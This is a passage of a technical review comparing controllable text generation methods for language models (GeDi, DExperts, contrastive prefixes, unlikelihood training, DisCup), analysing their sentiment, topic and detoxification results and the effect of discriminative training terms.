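Using contrast during generation removed most of the discussion of films. It also increased control more than hybrid training did. With plain training in both cases, moving from direct to guided generation raised the difference from 0.63 to 2.00. Some of the improvement in book-likeness must come from switching models, since the model that generated the guided text was more than four times as large and had never been fine-tuned on reviews. That model scored 4.18 for book-likeness without guidance.

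### What it changed in a guide

The results in the lower half of the table are less favorable to the discriminative term, because the guide trained without it steered more strongly in both directions. That guide's negative text was less book-like (3.62 against 4.02), and more of it resembled film reviews (16% against 7%). With only 50 prompts per condition and two ratings of each text, that last difference comes from a handful of texts.

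These results could mean that hybrid training makes a gentler and more precise guide, or that the two guides happened to sit at different points on the same trade-off between control and text quality. Krause and colleagues used the same steering settings in most experiments, but the same ω has a stronger effect when a guide's posteriors respond more sharply to each word. Raising ω for the hybrid guide might have produced the plain guide's stronger sentiment along with its less book-like prose. Testing this would require varying ω for both guides and comparing control at equal text quality, which the preprint's human evaluation did not do.

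The detoxification results were similar. The guide was trained on online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the prompts were chosen for their tendency to provoke aggressive continuations. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), unguided GPT-2 averaged 1.45, the hybrid guide 1.17 and the plain guide 1.13. On linguistic quality, from 1 to 4, the hybrid guide scored 3.44, the plain guide 3.25 and unguided GPT-2 3.23. With 100 samples per model, the two guides' toxicity scores are too close to tell apart. Even the larger difference in quality between the hybrid guide and unguided GPT-2 was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

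Detoxification also made texts end too early, which Krause and colleagues corrected by adding a bias. The guide reweights the end-of-text token like any other, and a text that has ended can't become toxic, so a guide trained only to avoid toxicity presumably does little to keep the text going.

The blog post states that hybrid training makes the models much stronger classifiers and helps them guide generation more effectively. The loss is designed to improve classification, but the human ratings for sentiment and toxicity don't support the claim about guidance. One reason may be that L_d trains the model to classify complete texts, while a guide has to classify fragments, starting from the first few words. A model can learn to classify a whole review almost perfectly from one revealing sentence near the end, but this doesn't help it guide the choice of the fifth word. Salesforce suggests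 that the plain loss, rather than the discriminative one, may give the guide better calibrated probabilities.

### Many topics with two passes

The best evidence for hybrid training in a guide comes from news topics. Here GeDi avoids a separate pass for every topic by classifying whether a text matches a single one. Each training text follows two codes, "true" or "false" and then the name of a topic. A sentence about how *Tyrannosaurus rex* grew so large would appear with "true" and "science", or with "false" and a randomly chosen wrong topic such as "sports". True and false pairings are equally common. To classify a text as science or not, the model scores it after "true science" and after "false science" and compares the two scores. To steer towards science, the guide uses "true science" as the wanted code and "false science" as the opposite. Both tasks take two passes, however many topics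 the system has.

The recasting gives the model less training in telling similar topics apart. In the full comparison, every training step on a football report lowers the report's likelihood under "rugby". With random false pairings among fourteen topics, only one in thirteen of a football report's false pairings is with "rugby", and the other wrong topics may be as easy to reject as "chemistry". This matters less with four broad news topics.

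Krause and colleagues trained topic guides on AG News with six values of λ. The prompts came from news articles and often didn't suit the requested topic. The guide with λ = 0.8 reached 74% attribute accuracy, compared with 61% for the plainly trained guide. Because 0.8 had the highest accuracy of the settings, the 13-point difference probably overstates the benefit of the hybrid objective slightly, but selection among so few settings is unlikely to explain all of it.

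The discriminative term would plausibly matter more in the recast version because neither code is enough on its own. Under ordinary codes, "positive" always goes with positive texts, so a model can learn the connection directly from the plain loss. In the recast version, "false" reverses the meaning of whatever topic follows it. A model that ignored "false" and wrote about the named topic would have a slightly higher plain loss but a much higher discriminative loss, because its posterior for every pairing would be one half.

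Human raters judged only the λ = 0.8 guide and unguided GPT-2. With the guide, relevance on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.95 to 4.41 for business, from 1.97 to 3.45 for science and technology, from 1.31 to 3.81 for sports and from 2.75 to 3.99 for world news. Linguistic quality fell from 3.44 to 3.21 for business and changed little for the other topics.

Because the topic is a word in the input, a user can also enter a word that the guide never saw as a topic in training. Guides trained on the four news topics could steer GPT-2 towards "space", "history", "education", "cars" and "climate". Krause and colleagues attribute this to the guide being initialized from a pretrained GPT-2, which already had representations of those words. Steering worked well after short, neutral openings such as "In a shocking finding" and less well after longer prompts. They tried only single-token topics.

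### The published version

In the paper published in *Findings of EMNLP 2021*, Krause and colleagues train every guide on the plain loss alone. The paper omits λ, the learned scale, the class biases and the comparisons that isolated the discriminative term, so it has no counterpart to the figures of 75.3% and 81.8% for MNLI or 61% and 74% for topics. They also repeated the human evaluations with new settings and three ratings per text, so the remaining numbers differ.

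For sentiment, the plainly trained guide now scored 3.73 for positive requests and 2.15 for negative ones when GPT-2 always picked the top-ranked word. Control over negative text was weaker than in the preprint, where both guides scored below 2. But the negative text now scored 4.21 for book-likeness, up from 3.62, and fewer than 5% of the guided samples resembled film reviews. The plain guide's main defect in the preprint had disappeared without any discriminative training. Different raters may account for part of the change, but gentler steering would also produce it. The change makes explanations based on the training loss less convincing.

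The topic results point the same way. The published experiment trained four guides, each on three of the AG News topics, and tested each on the missing topic as well:

| Topic | GPT-2 alone | Direct, trained topic | Guided, trained topic | Direct, unseen topic | Guided, unseen topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22% | 53% | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| Sports | 6% | 49% | 91% | 12% | 62% |
| Business | 4% | 35% | 55% | 10% | 36% |
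| Science | 68% | 59% | 83% | 50% | 84% |

The guided results for trained topics average 75%, about the same as the hybrid guide's 74% in the preprint and well above the plain guide's 61%. The two experiments are only roughly comparable because they differ in the number of topics, the length of the prompts and the steering strength, with ω now at 150 for topics. Still, the result suggests that stronger steering can recover much of what the discriminative term added. Steering towards unseen topics doesn't depend on that term, since these guides never had it. The gain over the baseline varied by topic, with sports rising from 6% to 62% but world news only from 22% to 30%.

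Toxicity results are hard to compare across versions of the paper because the published one reports the share of texts that raters called toxic instead of an average score. On prompts selected to provoke toxic text, a guide lowered that share from 60% to 27% for GPT-2. The same small guide lowered it from 57% to 21% for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's interface revealed only the 100 most likely next tokens, so the guide could influence only the choice among those. Generating text directly from the conditional model was much less reliable. In an automatic test on prompts that were already toxic, 83% of its continuations were toxic, compared with 79% for GPT-2 with no control and 67% for GPT-2 with the guide.

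### DExperts: contrast at generation only

A close relative of GeDi drops the discriminative term by design. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned two separate models on the plain loss, an "expert" on wanted text and an "anti-expert" on unwanted text. They then multiplied a third model's next-token probabilities by the ratio between the two:

p̃(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · [ p⁺(x_t | x_<t) / p⁻(x_t | x_<t) ]^s

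Here p⁺ is the expert, p⁻ is the anti-expert, and s is the strength, set to 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment. The steering at each token depends only on that token's ratio of p⁺ to p⁻, not on a posterior for the whole text, so it doesn't saturate when the text is already clearly positive or fade as the text gets longer.

Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with the GeDi guides that Krause and colleagues had released. They sampled 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts and counted how often at least one was toxic. The rate was 52.0% for unguided GPT-2, 21.7% with GeDi and 12.8% with DExperts. When the methods were used to steer neutral prompts toward positive text, 86.0% of continuations were positive with GeDi and 94.5% with DExperts. GeDi's text also had higher perplexity in the toxicity test, at 60.0 compared with 32.4 for DExperts, and Qian and colleagues likewise found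 high perplexity for GeDi after short prompts. Some of GeDi's high perplexity probably comes from the penalty on repeated words in its recommended settings.

The comparison changes the steering formula, training data and sampling settings together, so it can't isolate the effect of hybrid training. It still shows that models trained without the hybrid objective can steer strongly when they are contrasted during generation. About 650 toxic comments and a matching amount of non-toxic text were enough to reduce toxicity to roughly GeDi's level.

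Liu and colleagues also tested steering away from the anti-expert without using the expert. This still worked for toxicity, with a rate of 19.1%, although perplexity rose to 52.0. It mostly failed for sentiment. Steering away from negative text produced 60.7% positive continuations on neutral prompts, compared with 50.0% for GPT-2 alone, and only 4.4% on prompts that strongly invited negative continuations. Text that isn't negative may be neutral, so a model also needs positive examples to write positively.

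The ranking of the two systems may not be stable. In 2026, Lorandi and Belz measured sentiment accuracy of 91.2% for GeDi and 50.4%, about chance, for DExperts.

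## Contrastive prefixes: from two attribute values to fourteen

Qian and colleagues' contrastive prefix method contrasts attribute values only during training, whereas GeDi also contrasts them during generation. A frozen GPT-2 generates all the text, steered by one prefix for each value. Without the discriminative term, the method is ordinary prefix-tuning, so comparing the two isolates the term's effect much better than the GeDi experiments could.

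### Training the prefixes together

Qian and colleagues train all the prefixes for an attribute together rather than separately. The frozen model scores each training text after each prefix in turn. The loss is a weighted sum like GeDi's, with weights of 0.8 on the plain loss and 0.2 on the discriminative term L_d.

With fourteen topics, each text affects every prefix. A text about a company trains the company prefix to produce it and the other thirteen to avoid it, though the effect is strong only on prefixes that currently make the text plausible. Generation stays fast, at 0.643 seconds per completion compared with 0.507 for GPT-2 alone and 0.960 for GeDi.

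The sentiment prefixes were trained on 11,250 film reviews. One set of topic prefixes was trained on AG News, which has four topics, and another on DBPedia, a collection of short encyclopedia descriptions in fourteen categories such as company, athlete and natural place. For toxicity, one prefix was trained on toxic online comments and one on harmless comments. In the sentiment and topic tests, the model continued very short openings, such as "The book" or "The issue focused on". The toxicity test used 203 openings that aren't toxic themselves but tend to provoke toxic continuations.

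| Test | GPT-2 alone | Plain prefixes | With L_d | Perplexity, plain | Perplexity, with L_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 43.8% | 65.1% | 79.9% | 14.07 | 14.25 |
| Positive sentiment | 56.2% | 75.5% | 83.3% | 13.74 | 13.97 |
| AG News, 4 topics | 25.0% | 85.5% | 91.6% | 24.31 | 22.69 |
| DBPedia, 14 topics | 7.2% | 56.5% | 90.3% | 25.17 | 35.41 |
| Toxic text (lower is better) | 57.4% | 51.7% | 21.7% | 78.67 | 85.34 |

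The term improved control in every test, by 6.1 to 33.8 percentage points. Perplexity barely changed for sentiment and fell slightly for news topics, but it rose by 41% on DBPedia. Part of that rise may result from the better control, because an encyclopedia entry about a village is an odd way to continue "Emphasised are", and text that strays from the requested topic can be more predictable.

Each sentiment figure is based on 675 completions, so its sampling error is about three points. Variation between training runs is harder to judge because Qian and colleagues used a single random seed, but their experiments with fewer examples suggest that it could be large. With the discriminative term, toxicity was 18.8% after training on 24 examples per class, 31.1% with 1,000 and 21.7% with the full dataset. There is no obvious reason for more data to raise toxicity and then lower it, so training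 runs may often differ by ten points. The improvements on DBPedia and toxicity are well over ten points, but the improvement on AG News is not.

### Results from other groups

Qian and colleagues did not publish their code, so Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) wrote their own version for *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* and got comparable results. Lorandi and Belz tested only systems with public code and trained models, and the twelve they tested do not include contrastive prefixes.

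Two papers each trained plain and contrastive prefixes on the same size of GPT-2: *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022), which introduces a method called PriorControl, and *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The table averages results over the two sentiments.

| Source | Sentiment, plain | Sentiment, with L_d | AG News, plain | AG News, with L_d |
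|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 70.3% | 81.6% | 85.5% | 91.6% |
| PriorControl paper | 81.6% | 89.5% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | 71.9% | 78.7% | 84.8% | 85.8% |

All three sources found an improvement on both attributes, but it was smaller in both re-runs than in the original paper. Perplexity rose from 20.8 to 37.7 across all tasks in the PriorControl paper, while Ma and colleagues saw increases of less than two points. Neither re-run included DBPedia, where the original paper reported its largest improvement, so that result comes from only one training run per condition.

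### Film reviews again

According to its derivation, the discriminative term should not remove features that all the values share, and data from Ma and colleagues support this. They studied what they call implicit attributes, which are traits of a dataset that nobody labelled. Film reviews don't belong to any of the four news topics, but their topic classifier had to choose one, and it put up to 98% of the reviews under science and technology. The share of generated text in this category is therefore a rough measure of film talk. It was about 77% for GPT-2 alone, 91% with plain sentiment prefixes and 90% with contrastive ones, so the discriminative term left the amount of film talk almost unchanged while making the text more clearly positive or negative.

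Their remedy is a "general" prefix, trained on all the reviews regardless of sentiment. At each step of generation, the model computes scores (logits) for every possible next token, once with the specific prefix and once with the general one, and combines them:

z = α · z_specific − (α − 1) · z_general

With α above 1, this boosts tokens that are more likely under the positive prefix than under the general prefix. The film-talk measure fell to 85% and sentiment accuracy rose from 71.9% to 80.3%, slightly higher than with the discriminative term. Combining the general prefix with the discriminative term raised accuracy to 89.0%, so the gains from contrast in training and in generation seem to add up for sentiment. They did not for news topics, where accuracy was 86.5% with the general prefix alone and 86.7% with both. The general prefix also nearly doubled generation time, from 1.3 to 2.5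 seconds per sample.

Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Attribute Alignment*, had earlier tried adding a comparison with the whole corpus to the training loss. Their method feeds the name of an attribute value through a small trained network to produce vectors that the frozen model attends to, and a second set of vectors represents the corpus. One version of the loss raises a text's likelihood given both the value and the corpus, and lowers its likelihood given the corpus alone. This cut the measured resemblance to film reviews from 62.1% to 24.1%, but also lowered sentiment accuracy from 68.9% to 64.5%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the two sets of vectors were not fully separated, so subtracting the corpus also removed some of the sentiment.

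### Learning what to avoid

Qian and colleagues explain the toxicity and DBPedia results differently. For toxicity, they argue that the model has to avoid certain words and phrases depending on the context, and that plain prefix-tuning cannot teach this. Most GPT-2 output is already harmless, so training a prefix only on harmless comments gives it little information about what should change. The discriminative term adds the toxic comments as counterexamples.

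The evidence supports this fairly well. The plain prefix lowered toxicity by less than six points, although similar prefixes gave substantial control over sentiment and topic. Placing the written instruction "This is a non-toxic comment:" before the opening raised toxicity from 57.4% to 62.3%. The DExperts results match this pattern, since steering only away from unwanted text worked for toxicity but mostly failed for sentiment.

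The PriorControl paper also found an improvement in detoxification, on openings that were not chosen to provoke toxicity. The non-toxicity score rose from 88.3% with the plain prefix to 93.8% with the contrastive one. The contrastive prefix therefore removed about half of the toxicity that remained with the plain prefix, compared with 58% in the original experiment. A plain prefix looks more useful on these milder openings, so the claim that prefix-tuning can't detoxify at all is probably too strong.

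### Does the benefit grow with the number of values?

Qian and colleagues attribute the DBPedia result to the large number of topics, which they say makes the discriminative term push each prefix to capture the features unique to its own topic. This is plausible, because general knowledge of the dataset helps less as the number of values grows. A prefix that had learned only the style of film reviews would yield the right sentiment about half the time, whereas one that had learned only the style of an encyclopedia would yield the right topic about one time in fourteen.

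The number of values does not seem to be the main cause of the improvement, because four news topics benefited less than two sentiments. The improvement was 11.3 percentage points for the two sentiments, 6.1 for the four topics and 33.8 for fourteen categories. Both re-runs also found a smaller improvement on the news topics.

Percentage points may be the wrong scale, since plain prefixes were already right 85.5% of the time on news topics and had less room to improve. In the original results, the share of errors removed does rise with the number of values, from 38% for sentiment to 42% for news topics and 78% for DBPedia. But in the re-runs it fell between sentiment and news topics, from 43% to 24% in the PriorControl paper and from 24% to 7% in the results of Ma and colleagues. The many-values explanation therefore depends on DBPedia, which differs from the other datasets in several other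 ways.

One possible difference is how much training each plain prefix received. Training took 50 passes through the film reviews, 8 through AG News and 2 through DBPedia. Because the datasets differ so much in size, this came to similar totals of roughly 560,000, 480,000 and 560,000 texts, counting repeats. But a plain prefix learns only from texts with its own label. If the runs without the discriminative term used the same settings, each plain prefix trained on about 281,000 texts for sentiment, 120,000 for news and 40,000 for DBPedia. The discriminative term lets every prefix learn from all the texts, so it may have made up for plain prefixes being trained too little.

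The openings may also suit DBPedia badly. Yu and colleagues used the same openings and datasets, and their method reached 63.4% accuracy on AG News but only 33.0% on DBPedia. They suggest that GPT-2 has trouble connecting a category like "educational institution" with an opening like "Emphasised are". When the baseline is low, any improvement to the loss has more room to raise accuracy, whatever the number of values. However, their contrast with the whole corpus raised accuracy by only 1.4 points on AG News and lowered it by 0.8 on DBPedia, so having fourteen topics doesn't make every kind of contrast useful. The result fits the idea that the topics have to compete with one another, but the two methods differ too much for it to be strong support.

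The measurement is also a problem, because the topic classifiers and the prefixes were trained on different halves of the same datasets. DBPedia descriptions are formulaic, and many indicate their category in the first few words. A prefix could make the model reproduce a category's formula, and the classifier could then label the text correctly even if a reader would not find it a sensible continuation. Qian and colleagues collected human ratings for sentiment and AG News but not for DBPedia, so nobody has checked whether people can see the largest improvement.

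Film reviews are also longer, at a couple of hundred words, than entries in AG News and DBPedia, which average around fifty. Because L_d uses log-likelihoods that are not divided by text length, it should saturate sooner on the reviews. That would make L_d look weaker with two attribute values than it would on shorter texts.

An experiment within DBPedia could separate these causes. It would train prefixes on random subsets of two, four and eight categories, and on all fourteen, with and without the discriminative term. The number of texts per category, the number of updates per prefix and the openings would stay fixed. A single fourteen-way classifier would score all the outputs, so chance accuracy would stay at one in fourteen. Using several seeds and several subsets of each smaller size would show how much the results vary by luck. If the improvement from the discriminative term grew steadily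 with the number of categories, that would support the explanation.

Another useful experiment would compare four similar categories, such as albums, films, books and artists, with four dissimilar ones, such as villages, athletes, plants and companies. The gradient of L_d is largest for values that the model confuses, and a larger set is more likely to contain confusable pairs. An apparent effect of the number of values could therefore be an effect of their similarity.

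### Twenty-four examples per topic

The discriminative term worked on DBPedia even with very little data. With 24 labelled texts per topic, or 336 in all, contrastive prefixes reached 80.6% accuracy. Plain prefixes reached only 56.5% when trained on half of DBPedia, about 20,000 texts per topic, so a shortage of labelled texts can't explain their lower accuracy.

Training on the small dataset made the text less fluent, with a perplexity of 45.02 compared with 25.17 for the plain prefixes. On AG News, prefixes trained on 24 examples per topic were less accurate than plain prefixes trained on the full data (81.5% against 85.5%), and their perplexity was more than twice as high. With 1,000 examples per topic, accuracy rose to 89.5% and perplexity fell to 24.28.

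Qian and colleagues did not train plain prefixes on the small datasets. Their results therefore show that contrastive prefixes can work with a few dozen examples, but not whether the discriminative term matters more when examples are scarce.

### Training without labels

Qian and colleagues also tried to learn two prefixes from unlabeled texts. An encoder, built from another copy of GPT-2, reads each text and picks the prefix whose vectors lie closest to its own output. The model then has to reproduce the text using that prefix. Training hides a random half of the input tokens, so the prefix has to carry some of the information. Another loss keeps the encoder from assigning every text to the same prefix.

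The discriminative term needs a label, so another contrastive loss takes its place:

L_c = max( m − ‖p(z|x) − p(z̄|x)‖, 0 )²

Here z is the prefix that the encoder picked and z̄ is the opposite one. The two probabilities come from the model's likelihoods through Bayes' rule, as before. The loss penalises the model unless these probabilities differ by at least a margin m. After training, someone has to read samples from both prefixes to find out which attribute value each one produces.

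For toxicity, this worked well. The non-toxic prefix produced 17.6% toxic text, compared with 60.1% without L_c and 21.7% from training with labels. However, perplexity was higher, at 100.18 against 85.34.

For sentiment, the negative prefix failed: only 40.7% of its text was negative, compared with 43.8% from GPT-2 with no control. The positive prefix reached 77.6%. Both prefixes therefore produced mostly positive text, and the share of positive text differed by only 18 points between them. Without the contrastive loss L_c, the difference was 19 points. The loss moved both prefixes towards positive text without separating them further. A written instruction did better overall than either version, with 71.6% for negative text and 74.4% for positive.

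Qian and colleagues say the likely reason is that positive and negative reviews differ less obviously than toxic and harmless comments do. The encoder may have divided the reviews by something other than sentiment, such as the kind of film. A contrastive loss sharpens whatever division it is given, so without labels it may sharpen the wrong one.

### Sentiment and topic together

Generating negative text about a company requires control of both sentiment and topic, but few datasets label both. Qian and colleagues therefore combined Amazon reviews, which have sentiment labels, with DBPedia, which has topic labels. The simplest method is to train the two sets of prefixes separately and place one after the other, and the order made no difference.

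Their other method trains everything jointly. It treats each text as partly labelled and uses an encoder to predict the missing labels. For a DBPedia text about a company, the topic is known and the encoder predicts the sentiment. The model then scores the text with both prefixes in place. The loss also includes a term L_enc, weighted 0.4, that trains the encoder to predict the known labels. Each table cell gives the result for negative requests, then for positive ones.

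| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Topic accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with written instruction | 75.1% / 66.7% | 44.1% / 43.6% | 18.28 / 18.29 |
| Separate prefixes, concatenated | 66.0% / 81.8% | 64.9% / 71.2% | 18.17 / 16.79 |
| Joint training | 81.2% / 88.9% | 76.9% / 73.1% | 41.25 / 38.45 |
| Joint training without L_d | 61.0% / 81.0% | 38.1% / 45.3% | 33.84 / 28.13 |
| Joint training without L_enc | 78.2% / 90.7% | 86.1% / 86.5% | 78.03 / 61.35 |

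Removing the discriminative term lowered topic accuracy from 76.9% to 38.1% when the requested sentiment was negative, and from 73.1% to 45.3% when it was positive. Without the term, joint training was no better at controlling topic than a written instruction, and clearly worse than concatenating separate prefixes. The term mattered more for the fourteen topics than for the two sentiments, as it did when each attribute was controlled alone. But the topics again come from DBPedia, so this result doesn't show whether the difference is due to the number of values or to the peculiarities of the dataset.

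The accuracies measure each attribute separately, but a user needs both in the same text. If success on one attribute were independent of success on the other, joint training would achieve both in about 62% of negative texts and 65% of positive ones, compared with 23% and 37% without L_d.

Success on one attribute is unlikely to be independent of success on another, though. Gu and colleagues used their own version of joint training to control sentiment, news topic and toxicity together. When they asked for positive business text, the output was positive 87.4% of the time but on topic only 41.7% of the time. For positive sports text, it was positive 41.8% of the time and on topic 78.5% of the time. Gu and colleagues observe that some combinations are rare in real text. A prefix trained for one attribute steers the model toward typical text with that value, and a point midway between two typical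 texts may have neither property.

Negative text about science appeared easy to generate, with 90.0% accuracy on sentiment and 93.3% on topic. But one of the published samples for this combination is a complaint about the acting in a film. Ma and colleagues took their topic classifier from Gu and colleagues, and it labeled up to 98% of film reviews as science and technology. Some of the apparent success on science probably comes from text about films that the classifier mislabeled.

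Combinations that never appeared in training are harder still. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods on four sets of reviews labeled for two to four attributes. When training covered every combination, contrastive prefixes averaged 84.0% accuracy per attribute and a GPT-2 version of CTRL averaged 79.1%, though CTRL had the lower perplexity (54.17 against 79.29). In the hardest test, training covered the fewest combinations that still included every attribute value. Contrastive prefixes scored 79.9% on combinations in the training data and 57.6% on new ones. CTRL's accuracy dropped less, from 77.9% to 65.9%.

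The discriminative term could make this worse. If all the positive training texts are about hotels and all the negative ones about tablets, words about hotels help to identify the sentiment, and L_d rewards the positive prefix for using them. DCG, another method with a similar contrastive loss, also dropped, from 78.9% to 59.3%. But CatPrompt, which trains vectors for a frozen model without such a loss, dropped too, from 62.5% to 46.2%. The weakness may therefore come from controlling a frozen model through a few vectors. Zhong and colleagues did not test contrastive prefixes without the discriminative term, which would have shown whether it contributes to the drop.

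### What human raters preferred

By classifier, GeDi had far better control than contrastive prefixes in the tests of Qian and colleagues, with about 96% accuracy on both sentiment and news topics. Its perplexity was also far higher, at 106 to 151 for sentiment compared with about 14 for the prefixes. Crowd workers chose the best of several completions, with these results:

| Method | Best fit, sentiment | Best written, sentiment | Best fit, news topic | Best written, news topic |
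|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with written instruction | 29% | 38% | 17% | 29% |
| PPLM | 16% | 24% | not tested | not tested |
| GeDi | 21% | 16% | 49% | 17% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 34% | 22% | 34% | 54% |

GeDi came last for writing quality on both attributes, and on sentiment the raters' judgments did not match its near-perfect classifier score. Contrastive prefixes did best overall, although on sentiment the raters preferred the writing of both PPLM and the instructed GPT-2. The raters never saw text from plain prefixes, so their choices don't show how the discriminative term affected perceived control or quality.

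The short prompts probably put GeDi at a disadvantage. They averaged 11.8 characters for sentiment and 14.5 for topics, whereas Krause and colleagues had tested GeDi on prompts of at least 150 and 30 characters, respectively. GeDi steers most strongly at the start of a text, and when the prompt gives almost no context, strong steering of the first few words can easily make the text incoherent. One of its negative continuations of "The book" broke down into disconnected phrases and a long row of exclamation marks.

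Gu and colleagues got the opposite ranking with similar openings. Three professional raters, scoring fluency from 1 to 5, gave GeDi 3.08 and contrastive prefixes 2.26. The prefixes had lower perplexity, at 31.9 for joint training against 116.6 for GeDi. This test controlled three attributes at once and used reimplemented prefixes, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier ratings. The prefixes also produced much less varied text, scoring 43.3 for distinct words and phrases against GeDi's 75.1. That repetitiveness would explain both their much lower perplexity and their worse fluency ratings.

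## Penalising unwanted text directly: DisCup, Click and a pretraining comparison

A blunter alternative to the discriminative term is to identify unwanted text and lower its probability without comparing attribute values. Researchers have applied such penalties to single tokens, whole replies and sentences in pretraining data. The penalties work well when the unwanted property is found in particular tokens, as repetition is, and less reliably when it is spread across a text.

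### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, set out to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position, a rule supplies a set of unwanted tokens, such as words that have already appeared. Training then adds an unlikelihood term to the plain loss:

L_u = −Σ_c log( 1 − p(c | x_<t) )

The sum runs over the unwanted tokens c, and x_<t is the text before position t. The term is zero when the unwanted tokens have no chance of appearing, and it grows without limit as the probability of one of them approaches 1. Its gradient with respect to a token's log-probability is

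∂L_u / ∂ log p(c) = p(c) / (1 − p(c))

| Probability of the unwanted item | Downward push on its log-probability |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| e⁻⁴¹ (a whole news report) | 0.0000000000000000016 |

The push is strong on tokens the model is about to write and negligible on tokens it would almost never write. This suits repetition, because a model caught in a loop gives the next repeat a probability close to 1. The effect on the network is milder than the largest value in the table suggests. A network computes a raw score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The push on the unwanted token's raw score is only p, which never exceeds 1. The other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the probability the unwanted token loses goes to the most probable alternatives.

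The same formula is useless for a whole text, because the text's total probability is too small. Even a ten-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.3 has a total probability of only 0.000006. The last row of the table uses the earlier football report, which had a log-likelihood of −41 when the request was for rugby. The discriminative term still penalised that report with a weight of 0.269, because it compares the report's probabilities under different topics. An unlikelihood term doesn't make this comparison, so it has to be applied token by token.

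Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles. When it always picked the most likely next word, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Adding the unlikelihood term during training lowered this to 28.3%. They then fine-tuned the model for 1,500 updates by having it write continuations and penalising the tokens inside repeated phrases, which lowered the figure to 5.8%. They call this second stage "sequence-level", but it still penalises one token at a time. Perplexity on human text rose only from 25.64 to 26.72, and crowd workers preferred the final model's text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

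Attributes such as toxicity are harder, because no simple rule picks out the tokens responsible. Penalising every token in a toxic comment would mostly push down harmless ones. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 after "You", and "pathetic" a probability of 0.02 after "You are". The push on "are" is 1.5 and the push on "pathetic" is 0.02. Harmless training texts that contain "You are" will raise the probability of "are" again, but the penalty will have barely lowered the probability of "pathetic".

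He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, instead lowered the log-likelihood of whole bad replies. The gradient with respect to each token's log-probability is then always 1, however long or unlikely the reply is, so it doesn't vanish for long texts, but training can keep lowering the log-likelihood without limit. They therefore added the standard training loss on ordinary replies and stopped penalising a malicious reply once it was no longer unusually likely.

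Their models were small recurrent networks trained on dialogue. For each reply on a list of malicious ones, they searched for an input that would make the reply likely. With a model trained on technical-support conversations, they found such an input for 16.4% of the replies used in training and 12.6% of similar replies held back for testing. Negative training lowered these figures to 0% and 2%, while perplexity rose only from 59.49 to 60.42.

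The constant push had side effects on common words. "You" and "are" appear in many insults, and the model sometimes gave them low probability even in ordinary conversation. He and Glass exempted six such words and the marker that ends a sentence. In a second experiment, which penalised dull replies such as "I don't know", the end marker appeared in every bad example, and penalising it led the model to write long, ungrammatical sentences. Cutting the penalty on the marker to a tenth fixed this, but removing the penalty altogether made the replies extremely short.

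The name "unlikelihood" now covers both kinds of penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the name for a baseline that raises the probability of a preferred response and lowers that of a rejected one. The penalty for the rejected response has a weight between 0 and 1.

### DisCup: a classifier chooses the tokens

In *DisCup* (2022), Hanqing Zhang and Dawei Song use a classifier to decide which tokens to penalise. They train a prompt of about ten vectors, which works like a prefix but is added only at the input of a frozen GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For sentiment, they train on film reviews. At each position in a review, they take the most likely next tokens from GPT-2 without the prompt, using 70 tokens when training the positive prompt and 110 when training the negative one. A smaller GPT-2, already trained to classify sentiment, then scores the review so far with each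 of these tokens appended.

Let d(c) be the classifier's probability that the text with candidate c has the wanted sentiment. The loss at that position is

L = −Σ_c s(c) · log p(c | x_<t, prompt) − Σ_c s′(c) · log( 1 − p(c | x_<t, prompt) )

The weights s(c) are proportional to exp(d(c)/τ) and the weights s′(c) to exp((1 − d(c))/τ), each normalised to sum to 1. The first sum makes good candidates more likely, and the second is an unlikelihood term on bad ones. With τ = 0.005, the setting for positive sentiment, a candidate that scores 0.01 higher than another gets about seven times the weight in the first sum. The prompt therefore learns mainly from the few best and the few worst candidates at each position.

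The review's actual next word affects the loss only if GPT-2 proposes it as a candidate. The loss doesn't use the review's sentiment label, because the classifier scores every candidate. Once the classifier exists, the training texts can therefore be unlabelled, and a thousand of them were enough for competitive results.

Zhang and Song tested the method with and without the unlikelihood term, and also trained an ordinary prompt with the plain loss. In the table, a "negative opening" is one that GPT-2 tends to continue negatively.

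| Measure | Ordinary prompt | DisCup without unlikelihood | DisCup with unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive text after neutral openings | 78.08% | 91.58% | 94.98% |
| Positive text after negative openings | 40.88% | 49.92% | 64.96% |
| Negative text after neutral openings | 73.20% | 90.64% | 93.64% |
| Negative text after positive openings | 49.28% | 60.80% | 68.76% |
| Perplexity, positive requests | 38.23 | 44.20 | 48.71 |
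| Perplexity, negative requests | 39.55 | 36.72 | 45.60 |
| Texts with film words, positive requests | 69.60% | 3.94% | 3.24% |
| Texts with film words, negative requests | 56.56% | 3.51% | 2.97% |

After neutral openings, most of the improvement over the ordinary prompt came without the unlikelihood term, which added only about three points. When the opening had the opposite sentiment to the target, the term added 15 points for positive text and 8 for negative text. This may be because the gradient pushes harder against an unwanted token the more probable it is, and unwanted tokens are most probable after such openings.

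The first sum also lowers the probabilities of the bad candidates, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1 and raising the good candidates lowers the rest. The appendix to *DisCup* works through a simplified case with one good candidate and one bad one. The downward push on the bad token's raw score is twice its probability, and each of the two sums contributes half.

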